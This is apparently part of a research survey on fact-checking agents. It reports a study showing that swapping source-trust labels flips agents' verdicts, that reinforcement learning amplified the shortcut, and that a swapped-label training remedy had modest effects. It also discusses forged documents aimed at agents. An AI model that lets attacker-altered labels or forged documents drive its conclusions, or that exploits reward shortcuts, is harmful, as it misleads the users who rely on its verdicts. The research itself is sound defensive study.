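Developers sometimes supply a credibility cue deliberately. Many fact-checking agents, for example, receive a label rating each source's reliability. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose that this label should affect how confident the agent is and whether it looks for more evidence, while the content of the evidence should decide the verdict. They reason that labels can be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. An agent that doubts a source can also lower its confidence or search again instead of changing its verdict.

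This rule is too strict for some cases. If two sources contradict each other and neither gives reasons, their reliability may be the best evidence available. If every source is unreliable, "not enough information" may be the right verdict. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, so they count reversals (changes between "supports" and "refutes") separately from abstention changes (changes to or from "not enough information").

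The TRUSTSWAP test contains 1,584 claims. Each claim comes with pieces of evidence, their web domains, and a label of high, medium, low or unknown trust for each source. The agent gives a verdict, a confidence level and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence, although no further search takes place. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, counting only claims where the agent was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

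One claim was that the US immigration agency, ICE, had removed thousands of gang members. Both pieces of evidence came from the agency's website and gave figures above 5,000. With high labels, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent answered "supports" with 95% confidence. With low labels, its confidence fell to between 30% and 50% and it asked for more evidence, as the rule requires. But it also changed its verdict to "not enough information", even though the evidence was the same.

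Across five models, three datasets and two prompts, confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more evidence. Verdicts also flipped, at rates on the main dataset ranging from 7.6% for the untrained 4B Qwen model to 20.3% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

A flip can also correct a verdict. In another case, raising one Facebook post's label from low to high changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", the correct answer. But the agent was 95% confident both times, and an attacker who could change the label could have changed the verdict back. Most of the 4B agent's reversals (74%) occurred when every high label became low at once, a change that justifies less certainty but not the opposite verdict.

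#### Putting the rule in the prompt

Su and colleagues also tried stating the rule in the prompt. The flip rate rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, including from 8.9% to 20.0% for the trained 4B agent. They conclude that prompting is not enough, but the prompt also advised agents to ask for more evidence instead of committing to a verdict when only low-trust sources were available. The trained 4B agent was largely following this advice, since changes involving abstention accounted for 18.6 of the 20.0 points. The remaining flips were reversals, which fell from about 2.0% to 1.4%. These results do not contradict the earlier finding that an explicit weighting rule helped two Qwen models use sources' track records, because the instructions and tasks were different.

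#### How reinforcement learning amplified the shortcut

Su and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each claim, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward covered the format, the correct verdict and the use of evidence, and did not involve trust labels. Even so, the 8B model's flip rate rose from 10.5% to 15.0% on the main dataset. It also rose in the other five combinations of dataset and prompt, and in every training run.

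Every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false, so a model could earn rewards by treating a low label as a sign that the claim was wrong. If the 8B model had learned only that, reversals should have become more common, but they fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. Abstention changes rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. The trained model answered "not enough information" more often overall (26% of the time, up from 16%), so a changed label may have tipped more borderline claims into that answer. Accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.1%, so a developer watching accuracy alone could easily have missed the rise in abstention changes.

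At 4B, the effect of training was small and inconsistent.

#### Training on swapped labels

The remedy is to train the model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with high and low swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times, so a model that bases its verdict on the labels will lose reward on one of the versions. The reward does not discourage the model from changing its confidence or asking for more evidence.

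| Flip rate on the main dataset | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

At 4B, training with swapped labels lowered the flip rate by 13% compared with ordinary training, without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt, where it ranged from 7% to 35%. The agent still lowered its confidence when trust fell, so it had not learned to ignore the labels. Rewarding the model directly for using trust appropriately did not reduce flips on the main dataset, and neither did rewarding it for giving the same verdict on both versions.

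The improvement was modest, however. It came entirely from fewer changes involving abstention, while reversals, which are harder to justify, did not fall. The 29 claims whose verdicts flipped in at least four of five ordinary training runs still flipped. The remedy's 4B results also rest on three training runs, which would all show fewer flips about one time in eight even if the remedy had no effect. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

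The remedy had no detectable effect on the 8B model. The estimated change was −0.36 points (95% interval −2.21 to +1.33), and reversals rose slightly. Ordinary training had added more than 4 points, so the remedy did not come close to undoing the damage. One possible reason is that the 8B model trained with a learning rate four times lower, because the higher rate had made its training unstable. A lower rate means smaller adjustments at each step, so the same 25 steps may have been too few for the swapped examples to have much effect. Longer training would test this explanation. An 8B model is still small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about the largest models.

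### What laboratories' behaviour documents say

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reports that an earlier version ranked untrusted text last, below OpenAI, developers, users and default guidelines. Under that ranking, forged board minutes uploaded by a customer could not overrule the instructions of the company operating a vending machine.

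A ranking of this kind determines whose instructions the model should follow, but not whether a document's claims are true. An agent could refuse every instruction in a forged invoice and still accept its claim that a hotel stay cost $412.

A published document also does not show how a model behaves in practice. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document directly in training but cautions that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. Tests with forged documents would show how closely either company's models follow its guidance.

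### Whether the gains carry over to cues absent from training

Su and colleagues tested their 4B agent on two label changes it had not seen in training. When they replaced every label with "unknown", the agent trained on swapped labels had a flip rate 1.35 points lower than the agent trained ordinarily, a slightly larger improvement than on the swap itself. When they lowered high labels to medium and medium labels to low, the improvement was 0.57 points, which could be due to chance. Compared with training on swapped labels alone, adding a reward for consistent verdicts made the agent slightly better on the swap but 0.99 points worse on the lowered labels.

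These are new changes to a familiar cue, since the agent had seen trust labels throughout its training. Similarly, the fine-tuning against repeated tables carried over to new kinds of source but not to a new kind of cue. The corrections for reward models depend on a list of named features, and Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well their correction would work on other features. BiasReducer can choose different features for a new dataset, but only from its list.

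There is therefore little reason yet to expect an agent trained on swapped trust labels to also resist a copied letterhead or an invented citation. It could even substitute an untreated cue for the labels and rely on that cue more than before. Researchers could test this by training a model on several kinds of cue, leaving one kind out, and comparing its verdicts on the omitted kind before and after training. The test should also vary the evidence or the confirmed issuer, so that a model cannot pass by ignoring sources.
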